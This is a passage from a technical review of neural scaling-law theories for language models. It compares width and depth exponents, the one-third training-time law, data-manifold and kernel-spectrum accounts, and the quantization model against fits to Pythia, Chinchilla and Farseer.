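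Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer of a trained model turns the hidden state. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees and most middle layers by roughly 26. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all made turns of similar size. The remaining tokens, mostly the first in their documents, hardly changed in those layers. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state less, in roughly inverse proportion to the depth. The similar turns across middle layers are evidence against the idea that layers build ever more abstract features, because simple tokens would then stop changing early. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against the idea that the layers move the hidden state along a smooth path.

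They then trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network of the same width, so that width could not limit the result. When the layers of the 128-layer network had independent random weights, the depth exponent was close to 1. When its layers all shared the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent reached 3 for spread-out target probabilities but was about 1 for sharply peaked ones. They attribute the lower exponent for peaked targets to unfinished training.

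That exception weakens the argument, because language models also learn peaked targets and their loss is still falling when training stops. An exponent of 1 fits both explanations, so the main evidence for averaging is that successive updates point in unrelated directions. It is also unclear why the layers would behave alike. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) addresses this question and notes that, in models with linear attention, theory links the power law in depth to the data.

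### Learning sharply peaked distributions

The exponent of 1/3 for training time comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. They derive it from softmax and cross-entropy, using an expansion from statistical physics, but the idea is simple. Suppose that a model already ranks the possible next tokens correctly and only needs larger scores to become confident enough. Let β be the standard deviation of its scores. The model is then unsure only where the top two scores nearly tie. The share of such cases falls as 1/β, and so does the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to β falls as 1/β², so training slows down as it succeeds:

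dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²

This gives β ∝ τ^(1/3), so the loss is proportional to 1/τ^(1/3). The result holds only while β is large but still far below the value that the target probabilities require.

In a one-layer network with 128 outputs, the loss fell almost exponentially when the targets were flat and approached the predicted power law when they were peaked. The exponent stayed near 1/3 with more layers, with power-law data, and in a network that classified handwritten digits.

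For language models, Liu, Liu and colleagues fitted each Pythia model's checkpoint losses with a power of τ plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3, and OLMo models gave similar results. Once they subtracted the constants, the curves for Pythia models of different sizes coincided. This supports the combined formula, because it means the time term hardly depends on model size and can be subtracted before examining width.

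The derivation fits language models less well than its exponent does. Liu, Liu and colleagues estimate that the average unpredictability of text requires a β of at least 6.9, while the peaked regime begins at about 4.6. β therefore has only a narrow range in which it is both large and far below its target, although many individual contexts are much more predictable than the average. In Pythia, the scores also stop growing partway through training while the loss keeps falling at the same rate. The later decline presumably comes from changes in the direction of the weights, which the derivation does not cover. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions inside attention, each of which can add a term with an exponent of 1/3.

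### The best shape and the compute law

The combined formula determines how to divide a fixed number of parameters between width and depth. Since N ≈ 12m²ℓ, a model that is 1% wider must have about 2% fewer layers. The width term then falls by 1% and the depth term rises by 2%. At the best shape these changes cancel, so the width term must be twice the depth term:

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

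The best ratio of width to depth is thus the same at every size. If m and ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both terms fall as 1/N^(1/3).

A similar argument gives the best use of computing power. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, where D is the number of training tokens. If every run uses the same batch size and learning rate, D is proportional to τ, and the loss has one term proportional to 1/N^(1/3) and another proportional to 1/D^(1/3). At a fixed C, their sum is lowest when the two terms are equal. N and D both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as 1/C^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much computation. At this optimum, training time, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the ratio 3:2:1.

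The fitted Chinchilla exponents are close to these values. For model size, the original fit and the refit both nearly match 1/3. For data, the original fit gives 0.28 and the refit gives 0.366, on either side of 1/3. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the 0.28 to learning rates that varied between runs, so that D was not exactly proportional to τ. Combining the model-size and data exponents gives a compute exponent of 0.15 for the original fit and 0.18 for the refit, compared with 1/6.

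If τ is the variable that matters, training on the same text again should lower the loss about as much as training on new text, as long as the text is varied enough. Liu and Gore therefore argue that training is limited by the number of steps, not by the supply of data.

### Fits to three model families

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, to the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and to Farseer, a family of models Li and colleagues trained for a 2025 scaling-law paper. They fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients and the irreducible loss.

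| | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the size terms | 6 of 8 models | 235 of 245 points | 324 of 404 points |
| Width coefficient, c_m | 539 ± 52 | 381 ± 8 | unknown |
| Depth coefficient, c_ℓ | 7.3 ± 1.1 | 2.98 ± 0.21 | unknown |
| Best ratio of width to depth | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | unknown |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

The Pythia fit is the weakest for width. It uses six models to determine three numbers (c_m, c_ℓ and L₀), and it leaves out the two smallest models because their losses do not yet follow the formula. Farseer cannot separate width from depth because its models keep the two in exact proportion, so any split between c_m and c_ℓ with the right total fits equally well. Chinchilla is therefore the main evidence for a separate width term.

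Liu and Gore repeated the fit with free exponents, because a fit with fixed exponents cannot show that they are right. The fitted exponents for Chinchilla were 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. Those for Farseer were 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size, about three standard errors below 1/3, and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues had earlier fitted the same Chinchilla runs, but dropped the 40 points with the highest losses instead of the 10 with the least training data. They obtained 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data.

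The two data exponents differ by four times their stated errors, so the choice of points and fitting method adds uncertainty that those errors don't include. Both teams also chose how many points to drop partly based on which choices gave small standard errors, which makes the fits look more certain than they are. They had a reason to drop some points, because most of the excluded runs had stopped early in training. The width exponent seems to lie between about 0.85 and 1.05, close to the 0.91 from the fit without a depth term.

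With the Chinchilla coefficients, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has a loss of about 0.097 from finite training, 0.047 from finite width and 0.037 from finite depth. Width and depth together account for 0.084, almost the same as the 0.082 for model size in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Width accounts for about a quarter of the reducible loss. The Pythia coefficients give 0.066 for width and 0.091 for depth. Width contributes a substantial part of the loss with either set of coefficients, which supports premise 4, but whether it contributes more than depth depends on the fit.

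This support depends on the equation having the right form. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues did not derive the sum of separate terms from first principles, and they expect small models to need additional terms that involve both width and depth. Videau and colleagues' objection to adding separate terms for model size and data also applies here. A good fit shows only that some part of the loss falls roughly as 1/m, not that interference causes it.

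### Models of different shapes

The most direct way to separate width from depth is to vary one against the other at a fixed number of parameters. Such experiments measure how the two exponents compare. If the width term falls as 1/m^α_m and the depth term as 1/ℓ^α_ℓ, the same balancing argument gives a best depth of

ℓ ∝ m^(α_m/α_ℓ)

The best ratio of width to depth is constant only if the exponents are equal.

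The loss changes little near the best shape, which makes the optimum hard to locate. Liu and Gore estimate that any width-to-depth ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, though their formula gives closer to 7% at the two ends. They see this as consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape matters little. Kaplan and colleagues compared a wide 6-layer model with a narrower 48-layer one. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the formula gives the 6-layer model a loss 0.29 higher, roughly a tenth of a typical total loss, but the measured difference was within 3%. The coefficients come from different text, and 6 layers may be too few for the formula, but an inverse depth law appears to overstate how much shallowness raises the loss.

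*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang et al., 2026) trained 152 combinations of width and depth at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as N^0.46 and the best width as N^0.27, instead of both growing as N^(1/3). In the equation above, this would make α_m about 1.7 times α_ℓ, so if α_m is 1, α_ℓ is only about 0.6. The best models were also much narrower for their depth than the Chinchilla coefficients would suggest. At 50 million parameters, the shape with the lowest validation loss had 40 layers, which implies a width-to-depth ratio of roughly 8.

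This scan is broad and carefully documented, but its models are far from ordinary language models. They read text one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of 256 and a context of 256 bytes, so they may need extra layers to assemble bytes into words. Sun and colleagues also did not tune training separately for each depth or match the amount of computation. The evidence for a moving optimum is limited too. At sizes left out of the fit, the typical error in predicted loss was 0.070 with the moving optimum and 0.072 with separate terms for width and depth, but the separate terms were better at identifying the best shape.

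*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters. It recommends that width grow as C^0.34 and depth only as C^0.12, and reports that too many layers raise the loss. At a width of 512, for example, a 24-layer model had a loss of 3.468, compared with 3.435 for a 16-layer model.

Fahim and Karim's exponents do not follow from their own derivation. The derivation starts from a loss that depends on a model's shape only through its parameter count, so it gives no reason to prefer one shape over another. With the stated values, its final formula gives an exponent of about 0.28 for both width and depth. The fitted exponent for model size has a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.65, so it is consistent with no effect. They trained each model once and used the same peak learning rate for all of them.

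The measured losses are more useful than the exponents. The table compares the losses of their models of about one billion parameters with the combined formula's predictions, using the Chinchilla coefficients and ignoring small differences in parameter count.

| Layers | Width | Width ÷ depth | Measured loss above the best model | Same difference by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
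| 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 18 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 0.157 | 0.073 |

The best ratio here is 75, and at three billion parameters it is 61, both close to the predicted 64. But the shallow model does better than the formula predicts, as in the comparison with Kaplan and colleagues, and the deepest models do much worse. At seven billion parameters, the formula predicts losses within 0.004 of each other for models with 32 and 64 layers, but the measured loss of the 64-layer model was 0.119 higher. A learning rate that suits shallow models but not deep ones could produce this pattern, so we can't conclude from these runs that depth itself is harmful.

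Even with better tuning, the best ratio of width to depth can change with model size. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, tuned the learning rate and batch size for each shape and found that the best ratio grew roughly as √N, which amounts to widening the model at a fixed depth. The best ratio also depends on the type of data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), models of images and mathematics worked best at a ratio of about 5, less than a tenth of the ratio for language. Different coefficients could explain why the ratio differs between types of data, but not why it would change with model size.

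The shape studies disagree even on whether the best ratio of width to depth rises, falls or stays the same as models grow. None of them combines ordinary text, large models and separate tuning for each shape, so for now the evidence for equal width and depth exponents comes mostly from the Chinchilla fits.

### Superposition and the speed of training

In the combined formula, superposition affects only the loss that remains after long training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether superposition also affects how fast the loss falls. They used 1,024 features with frequencies p_i ∝ 1/i^α and trained a network to output each feature's strength multiplied by an importance of 1/i^b.

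Without superposition, the network learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency. By time t it has learned the features up to a rank of about t^(1/α). Adding up the remaining errors beyond that rank gives a loss that falls as

1/t^((α + 2b − 1)/α)

The exponent depends entirely on the data. For equal importance and α = 1.1 (Chen and colleagues write a for α), it is only 0.09, because the model takes a long time to learn the many rare features.

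They created superposition by compressing the features into m numbers with a fixed random matrix and expanding them again with its transpose. They trained a matrix between the two steps, along with a bias before a final ReLU. With superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/t in the middle of training for every α, b and width they tried. The exponent changed little when they let the network learn the compression too. It was 1.08 at a width of 128 and 0.99 at widths of 256 and 512.

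Their explanation is that random compression mixes common and rare features in every dimension, so the network learns all features at once. The errors on individual features did fall together in the experiments, but the mixing does not explain the exponent. In a version without the ReLU and bias, the same mixing gives all features a single rate, which produces an exponential decline instead of 1/t. Chen and colleagues say the origin of the 1/t law remains open. Superposition also doesn't speed up training for all data. Without it, their theory already gives an exponent of about 1 when feature frequencies fall exponentially and 2 when they fall linearly.

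At the end of training, the loss fell with width as 1/m^1.30 (± 0.01) for widths from 32 to 512. Chen and colleagues describe this as roughly in line with the inverse width law, though 1.30 is more than 1. The small number of features probably explains most of the difference. With 1,024 features, the Welch bound itself falls with an average exponent of 1.24 between these widths, because the widest networks have half as many dimensions as features.

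The 1/t law is compatible with the one-third law for language models because the two describe different kinds of learning. Chen and colleagues trained their network to reproduce feature strengths, using squared error and a ReLU readout, so it did not need the ever larger scores that slow learning with a softmax. They also measured the exponent only during a period before width began to limit the loss. If both processes occur in a language model, the slower one determines the later part of the loss curve. A thousandfold increase in training time would reduce a 1/t term a thousandfold but a 1/t^(1/3) term only tenfold. Faster learning inside the network could therefore be hard to detect in the total loss.

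## Theories based on the geometry of the data

Liu and Gore expect different data to change the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents, whereas an older group of theories predicts that the exponents depend on the data. These theories treat a network as an approximation to a smooth function and derive the exponent from the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, they all lie on a one-dimensional curve in the space of possible images.

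### Dividing the data into cells

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives the best-known version. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, with sides of length 1, and a network has to reproduce a smooth function on it. The argument has three steps.

1. The network uses its N parameters to divide the surface into about N cells and fits the function separately in each. It takes 1/s^d cells of side s to fill the surface, so s = N^(−1/d).

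2. Within a cell the fit is linear, because a ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. The error comes from the curvature of the true function and is proportional to s².

3. The squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴, which gives L ∝ 1/N^(4/d).

If the network could fit only a constant in each cell, the error would be proportional to s and the exponent would be 2/d. The reducible part of the cross-entropy loss has the same exponent as squared error, because a small error in the probabilities raises the loss in proportion to the square of that error. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares the result to solving equations on a grid, where the error of a fourth-order method also falls as 1/N^(4/d).

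With d = 12, the exponent is 1/3. Halving the width of each cell takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many parameters and reduces the loss to a sixteenth of its value. Even with a billion parameters, each cell would be 0.18 wide.

The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models implies a d of about 53. With d this large, a network with 100,000 times as many parameters has cells only about 20% narrower. Sharma and Kaplan use this slow improvement in resolution to explain why the power law holds over so many orders of magnitude. But the s² rule assumes small cells, and it may not hold here, because a billion parameters would give cells 0.68 wide, too wide for two to fit side by side in any direction.

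The Chinchilla exponent of about 0.35 is a better match for the theory because both describe only the reducible loss. It implies that d is about 12.

### Measuring the dimension

The formula explains little unless d can be measured independently of the loss. Sharma and Kaplan measured it in the activations of a trained network's final hidden layer, because the relevant manifold contains only what the network needs for its task. For each activation vector, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbor by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the share of these ratios above μ is μ^(−d). In two dimensions, 83% of ratios exceed 1.1, compared with 32% in 12 dimensions and about one in 5,000 in 90 dimensions. The method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated d above that.

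The theory did well on synthetic tasks. Sharma and Kaplan generated data with random "teacher" networks that had 2 to 19 inputs, then trained students of different sizes to imitate them on unlimited data. Four divided by the fitted exponent was close to the measured dimension d in every case. When they replaced squared error with the error raised to the power p, the exponent changed to 2p/d, as predicted.

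They also tested a case in which the exponent should be larger than 4/d. If the target is the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six, a network can learn the two functions separately. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two functions' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the larger of the two dimensions. The general prediction is therefore that the exponent is at least 4/d, and larger if the function has a simple structure that the network can exploit.

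A small network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset matched the formula well. But its test loss was higher than its training loss even at the smallest sizes, so the exponent may partly reflect a shortage of data. The power laws were less clear for three other image datasets.

The formula did not match for language. Sharma and Kaplan took 10,000 activation vectors from the smallest GPT-2 model, each from the last token of a different text, and found a dimension of at least 90 instead of the predicted 53. The lower bound allows this, but at d = 90 it only requires an exponent of at least 0.044. Vectors from a single passage of 1,024 tokens had a dimension of about 7, which would give an exponent of 0.57. The prediction therefore depends heavily on which texts are measured, and the Chinchilla exponent lies between the two values. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a single intrinsic dimension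 may not describe text well.

### Resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. With D examples on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so data can limit resolution just as parameters can. The paper calls this resolution-limited scaling and distinguishes it from variance-limited scaling, where the exponent is 1 regardless of the data.

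| What grows | What stays fixed | How the excess loss falls | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, N | Effectively unlimited data | About 1/N^(4/d) | Resolution-limited |
| Number of examples, D | Effectively unlimited model size | About 1/D^(4/d) | Resolution-limited |
| Width, m | A small dataset | 1/m | Variance-limited |
| Number of examples, D | A small model | 1/D | Variance-limited |

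The excess loss is the loss minus the value that the curve approaches. In the third row, this value is the loss of an infinitely wide network trained on the same small dataset, and it can be far above the irreducible loss.

The 1/m in that row comes from the random weights at the start of training. Wide networks with different starting weights make slightly different predictions after training, and the variance of those predictions falls as 1/m. A small deviation from the infinitely wide network's predictions changes the loss by one term proportional to the deviation and another proportional to its square. Positive and negative deviations largely cancel when the first term is averaged over many starting weights, leaving a contribution of at most order 1/m. The second term averages to the variance, which is also of order 1/m.

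Bahri and colleagues confirmed this with networks much wider than the number of training examples (about 100). After they averaged over starting weights and subtracted the infinite-width loss, the exponent was close to 1 for several architectures, datasets and loss functions. An exponent near 1 is therefore not enough to identify superposition as the cause.

Language models are usually far from these conditions, with widths in the thousands and training sets of up to trillions of tokens. Bahri and colleagues say that resolution-limited scaling is closer to how people train networks in practice. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that both types of scaling occur together, with a data-dependent exponent for the resource in shortest supply and an exponent of 1 for the more plentiful one. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon et al., 2024)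 reproduces an earlier observation that networks approach their infinite-width behavior as 1/m early in training, but later with a different exponent that depends on the task and the architecture.

Bahri and colleagues found that adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images considerably changed the exponent for dataset size in resolution-limited classifiers, whereas merging the 100 categories of a related dataset into fewer, broader ones did not. This fits a theory in which the exponent depends on the inputs, though the link to measured dimension was less clear for real images than for synthetic data. The results don't directly contradict the superposition account, because they concern the amount of data rather than model width.

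### The kernel-spectrum account

The same exponents can be derived without dividing anything into cells. Under suitable conditions, an infinitely wide network behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of features. Its loss then depends on the spectrum of those features, meaning the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure how much the features vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose that the eigenvalue of rank i is proportional to 1/i^q and that a model with N parameters captures the N largest directions. The variance it misses is

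Σ_{i>N} 1/i^q ∝ 1/N^(q−1)

This is the same sum as for dropped features in weak superposition, where the exponent is α − 1.

Bahri and colleagues relate the spectrum to the surface's dimension, d, by writing functions on the surface as sums of waves. The number of waves with frequencies up to f grows as f^d, so the i-th wave in order of frequency has a frequency proportional to about i^(1/d). Smooth functions contain little of the high frequencies. If the kernel (the function that measures similarity between inputs) has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as 1/i^(1+t/d). When they fall no faster, the loss exponent is t/d. More dimensions mean more waves at each frequency, so both the spectrum and the loss fall more slowly.

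Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and of GPT-2 token embeddings for Wikipedia text. In both, the eigenvalues followed an approximate power law from about the tenth rank onwards. The embeddings had only 768 dimensions, so the power law for text covered a factor of less than 100 in rank. A random linear map to more features could not extend the power law, but applying a ReLU after the map could, at least for the images. This suggests how a large network could keep finding useful directions after using up those in the raw input.

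Their solvable model draws data from n latent features with a power-law spectrum, mixes them at random into N features, and fits a linear readout to D examples. With the best regularization, the loss closely follows

L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^(q−1) − 1/n^(q−1)

when N and D are both smaller than n. The loss is a power law in N until the data run out, and a power law in D until the model is too small. If both exceed n and the data contain no noise, the loss drops to zero. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of such a drop in the language-model results then available, so on this account n would have to be very large for text.

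A very large n is compatible with a low intrinsic dimension because the two measure different things. In simulations, Maloney and colleagues found that d depended on how steeply the spectrum fell, not on n. The distances between neighboring points implied d = 12/(q − 1), whereas the cell argument would give 4/(q − 1). The 4 in 4/d is therefore not a universal constant. In a kernel-based formula from *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025), the dataset-size exponent likewise depends on the smoothness of the target as well as on the spectrum.

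### Newer tests of dimension and exponent

Clustering experiments, which involve no neural network, support the predicted relation between the data's dimension and the number of cells. If k clusters cover a d-dimensional dataset, the squared distance from a point to its cluster's center should fall as 1/k^(2/d). *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) measured this exponent on a range of datasets, and the dimensions calculated from it had a correlation of 0.92 with separate estimates based on neighbor distances. The result doesn't show that networks use their parameters to divide the data in this way.

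*The Geometric Wall* (2026) tested a similar relation for sparse autoencoders. In a controlled experiment with 113 curved manifolds, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature alone explained only 9% of that variation, but it predicted the error that remained. In the language model Gemma, dimension and curvature varied together across layers, and curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent. Geometry seems to affect how well a dictionary of features describes hidden states, but these results do not measure the language model's own loss.

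Direct tests on language models are harder to interpret because theories use different numerators in the formula for the exponent. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d instead of 4/d, and so derives a dimension of about 26 from the exponent of 0.076 and 5.7 from Chinchilla's exponent. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) reports accurate predictions of the exponents for both model size and data, but these predictions require an assumption about how smooth the target function is.

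Measurements of d also vary. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found 20 to 25 dimensions in the hidden states of language models as they reasoned, regardless of subject or model size. The formula 4/d would then give an exponent between 0.16 and 0.20, about half the Chinchilla value. Because researchers can choose both the numerator and how to measure d, a match between the predicted and measured exponents for language is weak evidence unless they fix both choices in advance.

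Some data may not have a suitable dimension. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) studies networks trained on random walks through graphs and argues that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. This objection is not decisive, because Sharma and Kaplan look for the manifold in the network's activations, which are continuous. But *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) shows that Sharma and Kaplan's method of measuring the dimension can also fail. In arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, a symmetric representation can place every number at the same distance from its two nearest neighbors. The ratio of those two distances is then always 1, so the method gives no dimension.

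Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, state that no earlier theory quantitatively predicts the exponents of a modern language model on natural text. Their theory uses two other properties of the data: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Without fitted parameters, its predictions closely matched the data exponents of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two text collections. This is better evidence that data can determine an exponent, but these exponents describe scaling with the amount of text, not the width of the model.

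### What counts as capacity

Sharma and Kaplan measure capacity by the number of parameters a network can adjust independently, so width matters only because it adds parameters. At a fixed depth, N grows as m², so the loss should fall as 1/m^(8/d). If depth grows in proportion to width, the loss should fall as 1/m^(12/d), which is 1/m when d = 12. The theory also assumes unlimited data, complete training and a manifold that stays the same as the network grows. The last assumption held fairly well in the synthetic tests, where the measured dimension rose by only about 10% between the smallest and largest students.

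*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) relaxes the rule of roughly one cell per parameter. In its version, the exponent is larger if the network can reuse parameters in several cells or if the target is smoother. But the loss still comes from cells that are too coarse, not from interference between features. Sharma and Kaplan mention that transformers might superimpose several manifolds in the same activations, but they treat this as a reason the measured dimension might be too high, not as a source of loss.

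The model of Maloney and colleagues comes closer to superposition. It compresses n latent features into fewer than n numbers, so the features' vectors must overlap. But every latent feature is active in every input and the readout is linear, so the model cannot filter out interference as the toy model of Liu and colleagues does. It can recover only as many combinations of features as it has numbers, and the spectrum determines how much variance it loses.

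## The quantization theory: loss from skills not yet learned

The quantization theory divides what a network learns into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, whereas theories based on the geometry of the data treat it as one smooth function. A model has either learned a given quantum or not. One quantum could be the ability to continue a numbered list, and another could be a single fact about a person. The loss comes from the quanta a model lacks, and it falls as a power law if how often text requires each quantum also follows a power law.

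### A learner that only memorizes

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a simple forerunner of this idea. Each example contains one feature, which determines the right answer. The learner answers correctly if it has seen that feature before and fails otherwise. If feature k appears with probability p_k, the expected error after D examples is

Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)^D

which is the probability that the next feature is new. Features much more frequent than 1/D have almost certainly appeared by then, and much rarer ones almost certainly have not. The error is therefore roughly the total frequency of the features rarer than 1/D. For frequencies p_k ∝ 1/k^(1+a), these are the features beyond a rank of about D^(1/(1+a)), and the error falls as

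1/D^(a/(1+a))

Frequencies that fall exponentially also give a power law in this model, but with an exponent of 1, which is much larger than the data exponents of language models. Hutter did not analyze model size. He considered the learner totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, though it might capture a true reason for scaling with data.

### From quanta to two exponents

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to model size. They made three assumptions. Prediction breaks down into discrete quanta, models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency of use follows p_k ∝ 1/k^(1+a). They also assumed that each prediction depends on at most one quantum and that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount Δ wherever text requires it. A model that has learned the first K quanta then has a loss of

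L ≈ L₀ + Δ Σ_{k>K} p_k

and the sum is proportional to 1/K^a.

How K grows depends on what limits the model. If each quantum takes c parameters, a model with N parameters can learn N/c quanta, so the reducible loss falls as 1/N^a. If each quantum takes T examples, the last quantum learned appears about T times in the training data, so Dp_K = T. This makes K proportional to (D/T)^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as 1/D^(a/(1+a)), as in Hutter's model. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

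Suppose that a is 1/2 and that learning each quantum takes 10,000 parameters and 100 examples in which it appears. A model with 10 million parameters has room for 1,000 quanta, and the missing ones account for about 2.4% of all uses. With 40 million parameters, it has room for 4,000 quanta, and the missing share falls to 1.2%. The 1,000th quantum appears in about one example in 83,000, so learning it takes 8.3 million examples in total. Learning the 4,000th takes 66 million. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes four times as many parameters but eight times as much data, which corresponds to exponents of 1/2 and 1/3.

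The result does not depend much on Δ being constant. If a model without a quantum can only guess from overall token frequencies, its loss is higher on rare quanta. Michaud and colleagues show that this adds a logarithmic factor but leaves the curve close to a power law.

### Do the size and data exponents fit together?

One can test the relation between the two exponents without identifying any quanta. The original Chinchilla fit gave an exponent of 0.34 for model size, from which the theory predicts 0.25 for data, close to the fitted 0.28. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues agrees much less well with the theory. It gave 0.348 for model size, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366, more than four standard errors higher.

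Results for training steps are also mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model in which the two exponents are equal. In the Pythia models, however, Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of 0.083 for size and 0.037 to 0.06 for steps. From the size exponent, the theory predicts 0.077 for steps, which is an overestimate.

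The theory also differs from the Chinchilla formula in how it combines model size and data. If either one limits the number of quanta, increasing the other does not help. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that read the same 100 to 400 million tokens repeatedly. Extra unique text helped large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts the same benefit for both. A version of the quantization law with a gradual transition between the two limits fitted the results better than either the Chinchilla formula or the original law. These results support an interaction between model size and data, but a theory without discrete skills could also predict one.

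### The sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on data they had built to satisfy their assumptions. Each input had 100 random task bits and 500 control bits. Exactly one control bit was on, and it selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular task bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtask frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

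The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, and networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. Many sudden improvements can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law.

The exponents matched the theory less closely. The model-size exponent was below a for small a and above it for large a. The training-step exponent was about 0.45 instead of 0.29, partly because learning time grew as 1/p_k^0.81 rather than 1/p_k, but this alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks may explain some of the remaining difference, because the loss must reach zero once a network has learned all 500. The data exponent was also too high for small a. Michaud and colleagues suspect that training ended before the networks had learned all the subtasks they were able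 to learn, since the number of subtasks eventually learned did grow about as predicted.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the required structure. It also cannot show whether width or parameter count measures capacity, because the two are proportional in a network with one hidden layer and a fixed input size.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, as it did on the parity subtasks, but on most it fell gradually. They suggest that most predictions depend on several quanta. They also acknowledge that a smooth process without quanta might be a simpler explanation, and that the abrupt drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

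"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta directly by comparing the gradients of different predictions. A prediction's gradient describes how each parameter would have to change to improve that prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The paper excluded tokens that a model could simply copy from earlier text, then took 10,000 of the remaining tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by gradient similarity. Many of the roughly 400 groups made sense. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, even though the numbers differed.

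The theory predicts that group size falls with rank in the same way as frequency of use. With a = 0.083 from the Pythia losses, the slope on logarithmic axes should be −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they applied the method to the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1.

This is weak evidence for the predicted frequencies. The exponent a is the size of the slope minus 1, so an uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope is more than twice the predicted value of a. The prediction is also uncertain. The Chinchilla exponent, which leaves out the irreducible loss, would give a slope of −1.35, and this fits the measurement equally well. Finally, the groups contain only skills that a very small model has already learned, but the scaling of larger models depends on rarer ones.

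### The same sum with a different measure of capacity

Weak superposition leads to the same sum, because in both cases the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features or quanta the model lacks. A feature of rank i with frequency 1/i^α corresponds to a quantum with a = α − 1. Liu and colleagues say that theories of discrete skills give the same results as their weak regime.

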